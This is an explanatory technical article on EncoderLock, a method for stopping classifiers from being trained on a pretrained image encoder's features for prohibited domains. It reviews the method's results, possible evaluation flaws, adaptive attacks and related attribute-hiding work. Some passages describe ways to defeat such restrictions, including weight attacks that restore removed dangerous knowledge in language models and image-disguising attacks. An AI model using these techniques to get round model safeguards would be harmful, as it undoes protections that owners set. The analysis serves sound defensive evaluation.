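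### Who minimises and who maximises

Ding and colleagues describe the whole procedure as a minimax problem:

$$\min_{\phi'} \max_{\theta_P} L_{el}(\phi', \theta_S, \theta_P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\phi' - \phi\|_0 \le M$$

Here φ is the original encoder's weights, φ′ the altered weights, θ_S the source classifier, and θ_P the probe on the prohibited domain. The expression ‖φ′ − φ‖₀ counts the weights that differ between the two encoders, and M is the limit on that count, N × R.

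Self-challenging training updates the encoder to minimise the EncoderLock loss and the probe to maximise it. The loss rises as L_P falls, so the probe maximises it by becoming more accurate on prohibited images. Step 3 is therefore ordinary classifier training with the correct labels.

The maximum is inside the minimum, so the formula scores each possible encoder by the best probe for that encoder. An exact solution would require the owner to retrain the probe after every small change to the encoder. EncoderLock approximates this by keeping the probe fixed during step 2, while the encoder's features move away from those the probe was trained on. A low loss at the end of the step may therefore mean that the features have become less useful, or only that the old probe no longer fits them.

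Step 3 tests whether an increase in L_P persists after a new probe is trained. If the owner raised L_P to 23 by swapping the positions of classes, the new probe learns the new positions, L_P returns to 0.3, and the EncoderLock loss goes back up to 5.17. If the owner instead merged the classes so thoroughly that a new probe cannot separate them, L_P stays near 2.3, so the round has made progress that a new probe does not undo.

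Ding and colleagues start each probe from random parameters so that the probes vary. This matters less for a linear probe trained with cross-entropy, because its loss is convex. Training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, so with enough training the old probe would do as well as a new one. A probe with several layers can reach different solutions from different starts, so a new start may lead to a way of using the features that the old probe would have missed.

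### What retraining leaves open

EncoderLock's "pool" holds one probe at a time: the owner trains the encoder against the latest probe, and the algorithm doesn't keep earlier ones. This is simpler and takes less compute than training against many probes at once, but a change to the encoder that defeats the latest probe could restore information that an earlier one had used.

Suppose the encoder can represent vehicle type in either feature A or feature B. The first probe uses A, so the owner's training moves the information to B. The next probe uses B, and training moves the information back to A. Each update defeats the current probe, but the encoder never loses the information. If this continued, the probe's accuracy in step 4 would stay high through round 100, and the owner would know that training had not met its goal.

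A simultaneous pool would make that back-and-forth harder. With k probes, the owner could minimise

$$\max_{j=1,\dots,k} L_{el}(\phi', \theta_S, \theta_j)$$

or the average of the k losses. If one probe in the pool used A and another used B, moving the information between them would no longer help. The owner would have to damage both. Whether such pools also stop probes that weren't in them is a separate question, which researchers have tested mainly on private attributes. A cheaper precaution would be to save each old probe and test it on the finished encoder. This requires no further training, although old probes would catch only those weaknesses that returned in nearly the same form.

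A failure that the owner doesn't notice is more dangerous. Step 4 measures what one probe learned with one training method, and the features may hold information that this method is slow to find. The owner's training might even make the information harder to learn instead of removing it, because either change would lower the probe's accuracy.

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) uses slow learning as a defence. The condition number describes how unevenly a loss curves in different directions. When it is large, gradient descent must take small steps to stay stable in the steep directions, so it makes little progress in the shallow ones. On a simple quadratic loss with the best fixed step size, cutting the error a hundredfold takes at most about 23 steps if the condition number is 10, and up to about 23,000 if it is 10,000.

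The method gives the harmful task a large condition number while keeping the model useful for its original task. In one set of experiments, on 90 pairs of two-way classification tasks made from MNIST digits, the method on average slowed linear probing of the harmful task without compromising the other task. The analysis assumes a linear encoder, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

An attacker who has the feature vectors can often undo this kind of protection by rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. For linear regression, the attacker can skip gradient descent and solve for the probe directly. An encoder trained with EncoderLock could in principle pass step 4 with features that look useless until somebody rescales them, so the owner should also rescale the features before trusting a low score in that step.

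The amount of training data also matters. Ding and colleagues use 1,000 images from the training set to build an EncoderLock restriction, but their attackers train on 10% of the training data, which is 6,000 images for MNIST. If the probes in step 3 are trained only on the smaller set, they may be weaker than the attacker's.

### When the owner has no labels

Unsupervised EncoderLock is for an owner who has prohibited images but doesn't know their labels. It replaces the classification losses with a contrastive loss, which compares feature vectors directly. As in self-supervised pretraining, the owner makes an altered copy of each image. For a batch of B images, the loss is

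$$L^{cont} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\text{sim}(z_i,\tilde z_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\text{sim}(z_i,\tilde z_j)}$$

where z_i is the feature vector of image i and z̃_i is that of its altered copy. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. (Cosine similarity can also be negative, in which case the printed formula may have no value. Contrastive losses usually apply an exponential first, and the actual training presumably did something similar.)

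The loss is low when an image's features resemble those of its own copy and differ from those of other images, which is the goal of self-supervised pretraining. Unsupervised EncoderLock puts the source and prohibited versions of the loss into the same log-ratio as before, so training lowers the loss on source images and raises it on prohibited ones. This is meant to blur the boundaries between prohibited classes. The owner also uses contrastive losses to rank the weights, and doubles N to 200. Ding and colleagues list a = 10 in their table of settings but recommend a = 1 elsewhere in the paper.

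This variant has no self-challenging step. Ding and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one because the loss acts on the features themselves, which makes the restriction "always robust to different downstream heads". They are right that the encoder cannot exploit a particular probe's quirks if training involves no probe. But the contrastive loss measures whether individual images can be told apart, not whether an attacker can tell their classes apart.

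The difference can be large. Take a batch of 60 prohibited images, with six from each of ten classes, and consider three possible encoders:

| Arrangement of features | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|
| Each image has its own direction, at right angles to all the others | 0 |
| Each class has one direction, at right angles to those of other classes | log 6 ≈ 1.79 |
| All images have the same direction | log 60 ≈ 4.09 |

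Moving from the first arrangement to the second raises the contrastive loss, as the owner wants, but it also gives the attacker perfect clusters. Only moving to the third removes the class information from the directions of the vectors, and their lengths could still carry some because cosine similarity ignores length. If training stops partway, the owner cannot tell from the loss alone how much a probe could still learn. Ding and colleagues saw small class clusters survive in their plots of the prohibited features and noted that a newly trained classifier could use them.

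An owner without labels can't run the challenging step, because step 3 trains the probe on correct labels and step 4 uses them to score it. The supervised version's stopping rule also requires labels. If the owner labelled even a few hundred prohibited images, they could train a fresh probe at the end and check the result.

### When the owner has only a description

Zero-shot EncoderLock starts with a theme, such as "military vehicles". The owner asks a language model (GPT-4 in the experiments) to write ten descriptions of images that fit the theme. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, then creates 1,000 images from the descriptions.

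The first set of descriptions may overlap, so the owner runs the pictures through a separate pretrained encoder and measures how similar the features are for each pair of descriptions. GPT-4 receives the scores and rewrites the descriptions that are too similar. In Ding and colleagues' example, pictures of an antique cannon and a futuristic tank scored as similar because both had a prominent barrel, so GPT-4 revised both descriptions. The process repeats until all pairs have low similarity or the scores stop falling. The owner then applies unsupervised EncoderLock to the final set of pictures.

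This refinement makes the pictures more varied but doesn't necessarily make them more like the attacker's. GPT-4's first list for the military theme included a hoverbike and a nuclear submarine, neither of which is much like an armoured personnel carrier. The owner still has to judge whether the synthetic set covers the vehicles that matter.

Zero-shot EncoderLock also omits the fresh probes because it uses the unsupervised loss. The owner could include them here by labeling each picture with the description that produced it, then training a probe to tell pictures of artillery from pictures of amphibious transports. These classes might not match the attacker's, but if the probe succeeded, that would be a clear sign that the features still separated the prohibited images.

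### Training cost

Restricting an encoder with EncoderLock took between 0.1 and 6 hours on one NVIDIA TITAN RTX graphics processor, depending on the network and the data. Using the restricted encoder takes no more computation than using the original. By comparison, the pretrained vision transformer that Ding and colleagues restricted in one experiment had taken about 2.6 days to train on 16 processors, or roughly 1,000 processor-hours.

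Ding and colleagues also timed the separate steps. The table gives the averages in seconds.

| Network and domains | Version | Choosing weights | Changing the encoder | Training a fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, MNIST → USPS | supervised | 0.8 | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| VGG-11, MNIST → USPS | supervised | 0.8 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNette → military vehicles | supervised | 1.5 | 59.2 | 53.1 |
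| ResNet-18, MNIST → USPS | unsupervised | 1.0 | 45.8 | none |
| ResNet-18, ImageNette → military vehicles | unsupervised | 1.8 | 455.2 | none |

The paper doesn't say whether these times are for one round or a whole run. One round seems more likely, because otherwise a whole supervised run on digits would take nine seconds, well short of the stated minimum of 0.1 hours. If the times are for one round, 100 supervised rounds on military vehicles would take a little over three hours, and 100 unsupervised rounds on the same images would take almost 13 hours. The latter exceeds the stated maximum, so those unsupervised runs would have to have ended early.

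The fresh probe takes up about a quarter to half of the time in the supervised runs. Training five new probes per round instead of one would make a round on military vehicles nearly three times as long, not counting any extra time to change the encoder against all five. A run might then take nine hours or more. That is still little compute compared with pretraining, so compute alone is a weak reason to rely on one probe at a time.

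### Related methods before and after EncoderLock

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) had already trained a model against a simulated attacker in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted to make a language model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would rather start from scratch. In a small experiment, they largely prevented a model similar to BERT from learning to identify people's gender, while leaving it able to learn to classify their professions.

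Henderson and colleagues' method combines adversarial training with meta-learning, which accounts for how further training will change the model. They found that meta-learning was essential and that simple adversarial losses did not make harmful adaptation much harder. EncoderLock's update is closer to the simple kind because it holds the current probe fixed and does not account for how a new one would respond until the update ends. However, Henderson and colleagues' attackers could change the whole model, so the result may not hold for probes on a frozen encoder. One way to test this would be to simulate a few steps of probe training inside EncoderLock's step 2 and choose changes that still work after those steps.

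Four of EncoderLock's authors also developed a method, which Hong and colleagues call NTP, that measures class separation in the features without training a probe. NTP lowers a quantity from Fisher discriminant analysis, which is small when the average features of different classes are close together and the features within each class are widely spread. If labels are available, this would avoid the contrastive loss's confusion between images and classes. But two classes with the same average could still be easy for a probe with several layers to separate, for example if one formed a ring around the other.

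Work since EncoderLock has mostly addressed other attacks rather than improving its succession of probes. *ProDiF* (Zhou, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper that shares two authors with EncoderLock, aims to protect pretrained models against extraction, which EncoderLock leaves out of scope. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) concerns attackers who can fine-tune the whole model. It assumes they know exactly how the owner built the defence, except for a piece of private information used in the process. They may retrain the network, imitate its parts one at a time, or rewrite its weights in a form that computes the same outputs. The paper also notes that a single successful attacker could give the unlocked model to everyone else.

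## How well does a restricted encoder resist classifiers it was not trained against?

In the EncoderLock paper's tests, the supervised version reduced most new probes to roughly chance accuracy on the prohibited domain, while accuracy on the source domain usually fell by only a few points. The restriction was less reliable when the owner had no labels, and probes on a restricted vision transformer kept a good deal of their accuracy on the prohibited domain. In the most direct test of unfamiliar classifiers, sixteen probes of different sizes all failed on one restricted encoder. But their scores suggest that each probe predicted the same class for every image, so the features may have been useless or the probes may never have trained properly.

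### Twenty pairs of digit collections

Ding and colleagues used each of the five digit collections as the source and each of the other four as the prohibited domain, which gives twenty pairs. For every pair, they restricted two networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, and trained a new probe with each network's default design on 10% of the prohibited training images. They trained the probes with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, and stopped after ten checks without improvement.

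The table gives accuracy on the prohibited domain, in percent, averaged over the twenty pairs. The last column gives the largest fall in accuracy on any source, in percentage points.

| Version | Network | Before | After | Range after | Largest source loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| supervised | VGG-11 | 81.4 | 20.4 | 8.5–41.4 | 3.5 |
| supervised | ResNet-18 | 76.5 | 14.5 | 7.0–30.7 | 1.7 |
| unsupervised | VGG-11 | 81.4 | 37.9 | 9.6–94.0 | 1.5 |
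| unsupervised | ResNet-18 | 76.5 | 25.5 | 7.0–88.9 | 1.7 |

Ding and colleagues also probed the older methods on nine VGG-11 pairs. The average across those pairs was 18.8% after supervised EncoderLock, 59.8% after NTL, and 74.1% after CUTI-domain.

The supervised version did worst when SYN-D was the source. A new VGG-11 probe still got 41.4% on SVHN and 40.9% on MNIST-M. Ding and colleagues attributed the SVHN result to the similarity between SYN-D and SVHN. They also found that an encoder trained on a complex collection was harder to restrict when the prohibited collection was simple.

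Repeated runs can differ a lot. With SVHN as the source and MNIST-M prohibited, the VGG-11 probe scores 32.2% in the main results and 14.6% in a later comparison of the same method on the same pair. Ding and colleagues give no error bars for the digit tests, so a ten-point difference between two pairs may only reflect variation between runs.

They also tried prohibited domains whose labels differ from the source's. With MNIST as the source and CIFAR-100 prohibited, accuracy fell to 1.19%, about chance for 100 classes. When the prohibited domain was EMNIST, which contains handwritten characters in 47 classes, accuracy fell only to 32.04%, fifteen times chance. The EMNIST figure is probably the better guide, because an attacker is more likely to want an encoder for a task close to one it already does well.

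### Owners without labels

Unsupervised EncoderLock often works, but it has little effect on some pairs of source and prohibited domains. With SYN-D as the source and USPS prohibited, a new probe on VGG-11 scores 86.75% on USPS, down from 93.57%. With SVHN as the source, a new probe scores 94.0% on the prohibited SYN-D, down from 97.0%. Accuracy on the prohibited domain stays above 50% for six of the twenty VGG-11 pairs.

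The contrastive loss can rise while the classes remain separate, which may explain these failures. Similarity between the domains probably also contributes. Ding and colleagues compared the collections using features from a separate network and found a cosine similarity of 0.89 between SYN-D and USPS, among the highest for two different digit collections. But accuracy for the same pair fell to 21.7% on ResNet-18, so similarity can't fully explain the failures.

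### The vision transformer

Most of the experiments use small networks. To test a larger encoder that people download, Ding and colleagues restricted a vision transformer that Facebook had pretrained on ImageNet photographs without labels. They used ImageNette as the source domain and a single dense layer as the probe.

| Prohibited domain | Prohibited: before | After | Source: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
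| CIFAR-10 | 74.99 | 36.70 | 87.26 | 86.83 |
| STL-10 | 73.50 | 10.53 | 87.26 | 86.80 |
| MNIST | 92.06 | 47.56 | 87.26 | 85.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.31 | 12.07 | 87.26 | 82.62 |

If a linear probe classifies nearly half of all MNIST digits correctly, the restricted encoder's features still contain plenty of class information. Between CIFAR-10 and STL-10, restriction reduced accuracy to chance on one dataset but left it at more than three times chance on the other. This gap is odd because the two datasets share nine of their ten classes and the unrestricted encoder handled them about equally well.

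The probes may also have been weak. The unrestricted transformer reached only 87.26% on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes, while the much simpler ResNet-18 reached 96.59% in another of Ding and colleagues' experiments. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they had tuned the ResNet-18 encoder to its source domain. Still, if a better-trained probe would have scored higher on the unrestricted transformer, it might also score higher on the restricted one.

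An attacker would still gain nothing from the restricted transformer's 47.56% accuracy on MNIST, because digits are easy to learn from scratch. CIFAR-100 is harder to judge. Its 5,000 photographs (a tenth of the training set) are few for a hundred classes, so a network trained on them from scratch would struggle too. Ding and colleagues don't report train-from-scratch accuracy for the transformer.

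### Military vehicles

For military vehicles, Ding and colleagues restricted a ResNet-18 encoder with ImageNette as the source domain. They tested all versions of EncoderLock on real photographs, including the zero-shot versions that had used only synthetic images.

| What the owner had | ImageNette | Military vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 96.59 | 60.55 |
| Labelled photographs | 94.17 | 11.48 |
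| Unlabelled photographs | 93.43 | 18.34 |
| A theme, with refined descriptions | 92.86 | 23.69 |
| A theme, with GPT-4's first descriptions | not given | 38.61 |
| A theme, with descriptions by military enthusiasts | not given | 41.81 |

Refining the descriptions made a large difference, and so did the quality of the synthetic pictures. When the image generator ran for 5 steps instead of 50, the probe's accuracy rose from 23.69% to 46.25%. Adding heavy noise to the pictures had about the same effect. On the vision transformer, the probe's accuracy was 21.56% with the supervised version, 18.15% with the unsupervised version and 29.26% with the zero-shot version.

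Ding and colleagues also made heat maps of the image regions that most affected the output. On a picture of a tank, the unrestricted encoder responded mainly to the gun barrel. After supervised EncoderLock, it responded to the tracks, and the probe misclassified the tank as an armoured support vehicle. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that the restriction works. It could also be a concern, because tracks help distinguish a tank from wheeled vehicles, and another classifier might learn to use them.

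### Damage to admissible domains

The military restriction hurt the encoder's accuracy on video game weapons more than on ordinary vehicles or animals. Ding and colleagues think this is because rifles, like tanks, have barrels. The damage could be far worse on digits. With SVHN as the source and USPS prohibited, accuracy on MNIST fell from 95.3% to 12.0%, even though MNIST was admissible. The probe on USPS itself scored higher, at 19.7%.

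Averaged over the nine comparison pairs, a new probe on an admissible digit collection gets about 81% on the unrestricted encoder and 60% after supervised EncoderLock. NTL leaves 62% and CUTI-domain 74%, so EncoderLock's precision on the source domain doesn't extend to other digits. (The 81% corrects what looks like a copying error. The comparison tables give 53.8% for SVHN on the unrestricted SYN-D encoder, while the main results give 90.4%.)

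Ding and colleagues report a more favourable result using their own measure, the Protection Performance Index. It divides the factor by which accuracy falls on the prohibited domain by the factor by which it falls on the admissible one. A method can therefore score well despite badly damaging an admissible domain, as long as it damages the prohibited one even more. With MNIST as the source and USPS prohibited, EncoderLock cuts accuracy on SYN-D from 69.6% to 14.5%, while NTL cuts it only to 38.6%. EncoderLock still scores higher on the index, at about 2.4 to NTL's 0.7.

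Damage to other domains can be desirable. An owner who wants to block handwritten digits in general needs the restriction to spread from one collection to another, and sometimes it doesn't. With SYN-D as the source and MNIST prohibited, a new probe gets 11.9% on MNIST but 90.4% on USPS, which also consists of greyscale handwritten digits. The restriction would therefore barely hinder an attacker who wanted to classify digits from American postcodes.

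How far the damage spreads is also hard to predict. When SVHN was the source and MNIST-M was prohibited, accuracy fell to 17.3% on MNIST but was still 93.1% on USPS. By Ding and colleagues' measure, MNIST and USPS are about equally similar to MNIST-M (0.58 and 0.55).

### More data and training from scratch

An attacker who learns of the defence might collect more pictures. Ding and colleagues raised the attacker's share of the prohibited training data from 10% to 100%. Accuracy stayed low for both the supervised and unsupervised versions, though protection weakened slightly as the data grew. The weakening suggests that the features still held some information about the classes, since more data should not have helped otherwise.

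The EncoderLock paper compares training from scratch with probing VGG-11 encoders restricted by supervised EncoderLock, on three pairs of datasets: MNIST to USPS, USPS to MNIST, and MNIST-M to USPS. Accuracy on the source domain fell by 0.07%, 0.25% and 0.17%, within the 2% the paper allows. On the prohibited domain, the probe on the restricted encoder ended with lower accuracy than the network trained from scratch, while the probe on the unrestricted encoder stayed above that network throughout. All three restricted encoders are therefore secure by the paper's definition.

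These pairs make the test easy to pass, though, because a network can learn greyscale digits with little help. A pretrained encoder helps most when the task is hard and labelled pictures are scarce, as with military vehicles, but Ding and colleagues don't report the comparison for that case. The military encoders would also exceed the 2% limit on lost source accuracy, since even the supervised version lost 2.4 points on ImageNette. The average VGG-11 encoder would exceed it too with USPS or SVHN as its source, having lost 3.0 and 3.5 points respectively.

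### Sixteen probes and four scores

Ding and colleagues' main test of unfamiliar classifiers uses one restricted VGG-11 encoder, with MNIST as the source and USPS prohibited. They trained sixteen new probes on it, with one to four layers, hidden layers of 256 to 4,096 units, and 0.25 million to 136 million parameters. Every probe design reached at least 99.09% accuracy on MNIST, but none exceeded 17.89% on USPS. Ding and colleagues credit self-challenging training for this resistance.

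The sixteen USPS scores take only four values. Each value equals the share of the 2,007 USPS test images that show one particular digit, based on the counts Stanford lists with its copy of the data.

| Score on USPS | Probes with this score | Digit with the same share | Test images of that digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.89% | 12 | 0 | 359 |
| 13.15% | 2 | 1 | 264 |
| 9.87% | 1 | 2 | 198 |
| 8.47% | 1 | 6 | 170 |

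A classifier that labels every image 0 gets only the 359 zeros right, an accuracy of 17.89%. So twelve of the probes probably answered 0 for every image, two answered 1, one answered 2 and one answered 6.

All sixteen probes got a number of images right that equals the count of some digit. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because only six of the 190 possible scores, which run from 170 to 359, equal such a count.

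The same pattern appears in the main digit results. The VGG-11 score for MNIST to USPS and the ResNet-18 score for SYN-D to USPS are again both 8.47%. The VGG-11 score for USPS to MNIST is 11.35%, exactly the share of 1s in the MNIST test set (1,135 of 10,000 images). Most of the other scores don't match the share of any single digit, so this pattern can't account for all of EncoderLock's success.

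### Collapsed features or failed training

The owner would hope the explanation is that the features collapsed, meaning that the encoder gives every USPS image the same or nearly the same vector. This could happen because the last layers of VGG-11 replace negative values with zero. If the restriction pushed every value below zero for USPS images, each feature vector would be all zeros, and no classifier of any size could tell one digit from another.

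A probe trained on collapsed features can still learn how common each digit is. The best it can do is always predict the most common label in its training data, which in USPS is 0 (1,194 of 7,291 training images). The twelve probes that predicted 0 fit this explanation well.

The other four probes don't fit it so well. A random tenth of the training set might contain more 1s than 0s by chance, but it would almost never contain more 2s or 6s than 0s (the full set has 731 2s and 664 6s). A probe that always answers 6 is therefore less accurate than one that always answers the most common digit. Unless Ding and colleagues gave the attacker equal numbers of each digit, at least two of these probes had not finished learning even which digit was most common.

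Failed training could produce the same scores from features that still carry information. Suppose one feature is 1,000.01 for every 3 and 999.99 for every 8. It separates the two digits perfectly, but with this feature and a constant term, ordinary gradient descent on squared error has a condition number of about 10¹⁶, and the probe would in practice never learn to use the difference. Each step would raise or lower a class's score for all the images together, so the probe might assign every image to the same class, and which class could depend on when training stopped. If the attacker subtracts 1,000 and divides by 0.01, the feature becomes 1 for a 3 and −1 for an 8, and the condition number falls to 1.

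EncoderLock could plausibly create features like these, because its loss rewards confident errors and large feature values make such errors easy to produce. The early stopping rule would make the problem worse, because it ends a probe's training after ten checks without progress. Training for longer without the rule might not help.

There is some evidence for collapse. Ding and colleagues' feature plots, made with MNIST-M as the source, show little sign of the USPS classes after supervised EncoderLock, and their conference slides label a feature plot "latent space collapse". But the plots come from t-SNE, which flattens features into two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. It doesn't preserve distances, so it can't show how much two features differ, if at all.

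The probes also did well on the source domain, and the standard probe got 96.35% on USPS before the restriction, so the training method works on ordinary features. It stopped working on the restricted ones, and Ding and colleagues report nothing that would distinguish between the two explanations.

Self-challenging training doesn't distinguish them either, because it stops once a fresh probe's accuracy falls below the goal, whatever the reason for the drop. If the owner's probes and the later test probes were trained in much the same way, the restriction could have depended on a weakness they all shared. The sixteen probes differ in depth and width, but apparently not in how they were trained.

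### How weak attacks have flattered other defences

Researchers had met this problem in work on adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Attackers usually find these changes by following gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. The classifiers were still easy to fool, and their attacks, which worked around the missing gradients, broke six of the seven defences completely and the other in part.

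One warning sign of a flawed attack is that it does badly when it should succeed trivially. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always fool a classifier, so if an attack fails even then, the attack itself is flawed. Similarly, an attacker can score 17.89% on the USPS test while ignoring the features, so a lower score reflects the probe's training as well as the encoder.

By 2020, researchers knew that they should attack their own defences, but many still did it poorly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry (2020) got past thirteen defences, though most of the inventors had tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single attack worked on all thirteen. The four researchers worked out what each defence depended on and designed an attack for that.

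*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) raises a similar concern about language models that developers have altered to remove dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security. One attack uses gradients to search for a prompt that brings the knowledge back, but the altered models' gradients are probably uninformative. Attacks that changed the weights often restored accuracy to nearly the original model's level. An evaluator who had tried only the prompt search might have missed that the knowledge was recoverable.

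Attacks that target individual components have also defeated defences for encoder services. B4B aims to prevent customers from copying an encoder. It estimates how much of the feature space a customer's queries cover, degrades the features accordingly and transforms them differently for different customers. *I Can Still Steal Your Encoder* (2026) describes an attack that gets around all three measures and produces a copy with little loss of quality. Copying is a different threat from probing, but defences against both rely on making features less useful to one kind of customer.

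As of October 2026, nobody outside the original team appears to have published an attack on EncoderLock, and NTLBench doesn't include it. Hong and colleagues list eleven restriction methods in their survey, and none of the inventors tested their method against both retraining on source data and retraining on prohibited data. EncoderLock's inventors tested probing more thoroughly than most, but the evidence for its resistance still comes from their own experiments.

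### What an adaptive test would add

The easiest check is to look at the features. For the USPS test set, an evaluator could report how long the vectors are, how much each feature varies from image to image, and how many vectors are distinct. If all the vectors are identical, no classifier can use that encoder's features to tell those images apart. If they differ only in the sixth decimal place, an attacker's success may depend on how many digits the service returns.

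If the features do vary, the evaluator should rescale them before training anything. The simplest way is to subtract each feature's average and divide by its standard deviation, both calculated from the attacker's training images. Whitening also removes correlations between features.

The next step is a solver that can't get stuck. The one-layer probe in Ding and colleagues' test has about 250,000 parameters for ten outputs, so the encoder must supply about 25,000 features. Put the rescaled features of n training images into a matrix Z with one row per image, and the labels into a matrix Y with ten columns, where each row has a 1 for the correct digit and 0 elsewhere. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, has the exact solution

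$$W = Z^\top (ZZ^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} Y$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A tenth of the USPS training set is 729 images, so the computer has to invert only a 729 × 729 matrix, which takes well under a second. There is no learning rate, random start or early stopping to blame for a bad result. The evaluator would still try several values of λ, since too strong a penalty can hide a weak signal.

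Linear regression would miss classes that only a curved boundary can separate. Kernel ridge regression covers many curved boundaries by replacing ZZᵀ with a table of similarities between images, and it keeps the guarantee because it also has an exact solution. A nearest-neighbour classifier needs no training. It labels each new image by the training images with the closest features, and multiplying every feature by the same number or shifting every vector by the same amount doesn't change its labels.

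Probes with several layers have no such guarantee, so the evaluator has to train many of them, with different random starts and with learning rates that span several powers of ten. A fresh probe on this pair likely takes about 8.8 seconds, so a hundred would take about fifteen minutes. The evaluator should report the test accuracy of the probe that did best on the attacker's own validation images, because an attacker would keep that one. If most of the hundred probes failed, their average accuracy would be low even if one succeeded.

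It also helps to test the attack itself. The evaluator could take the unrestricted encoder's USPS features, which support 96% accuracy, and divide them by 10,000 or add a large constant to all of them. Neither change removes the information, so if the attack can't recover it, the attack's failure on the restricted encoder is little evidence that the restriction works.

If the attacker has an open copy, the evaluator should also train probes on earlier layers, because resistance can vary by layer. In *Beyond Forgetting*, one of the two main language model variants resisted attempts at every layer to read out the removed knowledge, but the other was vulnerable in the middle layers.

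Finally, an attacker can change the images instead of the classifier. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* used 0.5% of the permitted data to disguise images from the prohibited domain, which raised accuracy on that domain by up to 44.8 percentage points for NTL and 54.0 for CUTI-domain. That attack used the owner's classifier. Against EncoderLock, an attacker could disguise the training images in the same way and then train a new probe on their features. This would test whether the restriction holds for anything other than the raw USPS images the owner trained it on.

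## Has training against several probes at once stopped new ones?

Training an encoder against several probes at once hasn't reliably stopped new ones. It has weakened them in some experiments and made no difference in others. The evidence comes from attribute hiding, where researchers have trained encoders against classifiers for about a decade and have sometimes checked the result with a new probe.

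When the goal is to hide an attribute, the attacker lacks the original inputs and any edge over chance counts as a leak, so a failure there doesn't mean that a domain restriction would fail. But for both problems, we need to know how well results against the probes used in training predict the success of a probe trained afterwards.

### One adversary and one fresh probe

Elazar and Goldberg trained encoders on tweets for two tasks. The sentiment task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, and the mention task was to predict whether it had named another user. A second classifier, the adversary, learned to predict the tweet author's race, gender or age from the encoder's feature vector. The race labels were proxies based on dialect. Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

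The encoder and the adversary learned at the same time, with a gradient reversal layer between them. This layer passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients by −λ on their way back to the encoder. Each training step therefore improves the adversary while adjusting the encoder to make the adversary worse.

Elazar and Goldberg found that a new probe could still predict race from an encoder after adversarial training appeared to have succeeded completely. After 50 epochs on the sentiment task, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy. They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture on the same data, and it reached 56.0%. On 166,000 further tweets that weren't used in the adversarial training, accuracy rose to 59.7%.

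For the other pairs of task and attribute, the adversary's accuracy also ended near 50%, and the fresh probe's was again higher. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Task, hidden attribute | Fresh probe: no defence | Fresh probe: after adversarial training | Task: no defence | Task: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
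| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

Adversarial training removed 59% of the race leak from the sentiment encoder and 39% from the mention encoder, but only 22% of the age leak and 16% of the gender leak, with each leak measured as the distance from 50%.

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the encoder had overfit, removing the attribute from its training tweets without learning to remove it from others. They trained fresh probes on 90% of the encoder's training tweets and scored them on the other 10%. The probes still reached 64.3% for race on the mention task and 58.1% for gender, so the information was present even in the tweets where the adversary had failed to find it.

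More likely, the adversary was always slightly out of date. It had to learn from features that changed at every step, while the fresh probe could train for as long as it needed on fixed features. An adversary at 49.0% may have stopped detecting information that was still in the features.

Elazar and Goldberg also found that rare words accounted for part of the leak. They trained ten new probes on ten encoders and looked for tweets where at least nine probes correctly predicted the author's race. The words in these tweets were rarer than those in tweets where the probes split evenly. A rare word that strongly marks one group appears in few training steps, so the encoder is rarely trained to hide it.

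### Larger and more numerous adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. They widened its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, increased its weight λ, and trained against two, three or five adversaries with different random initializations. The fresh probe still had 300 hidden units. The table shows how many percentage points the fresh probe's accuracy was from 50%. The race figures come from the sentiment task and the others from the mention task.

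| Adversary used in training | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| One, 300 units, λ = 1 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| 500 units | 6.7 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| 2,000 units | 8.1 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| 8,000 units | 7.1 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| λ = 1.5 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 6.8 |
| λ = 3 | 10.2 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| λ = 5 | task failed | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Two adversaries | 7.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Three adversaries | 6.5 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
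| Five adversaries | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

Training against five adversaries worked better than training against one for all three attributes, and no other change did as well on all three. But the gain for race is only 1.2 points, and with 10,000 test tweets, each score has a standard error of about half a point, not counting variation between training runs. Adding adversaries also didn't help steadily, since two did worse than one for both race and age. Training against an 8,000-unit adversary left slightly more information about age than training with no adversary.

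The ensemble results also don't separate the effect of having more adversaries from the effect of stronger adversarial pressure. Elazar and Goldberg added up the adversaries' losses, so five adversaries could push the encoder up to five times as hard as one. For gender and age, a single adversary with a larger λ did about as well as five adversaries, or better, which suggests that the extra pressure may explain much of the improvement. The extra pressure can't explain the result for race, where every larger λ made the leak worse.

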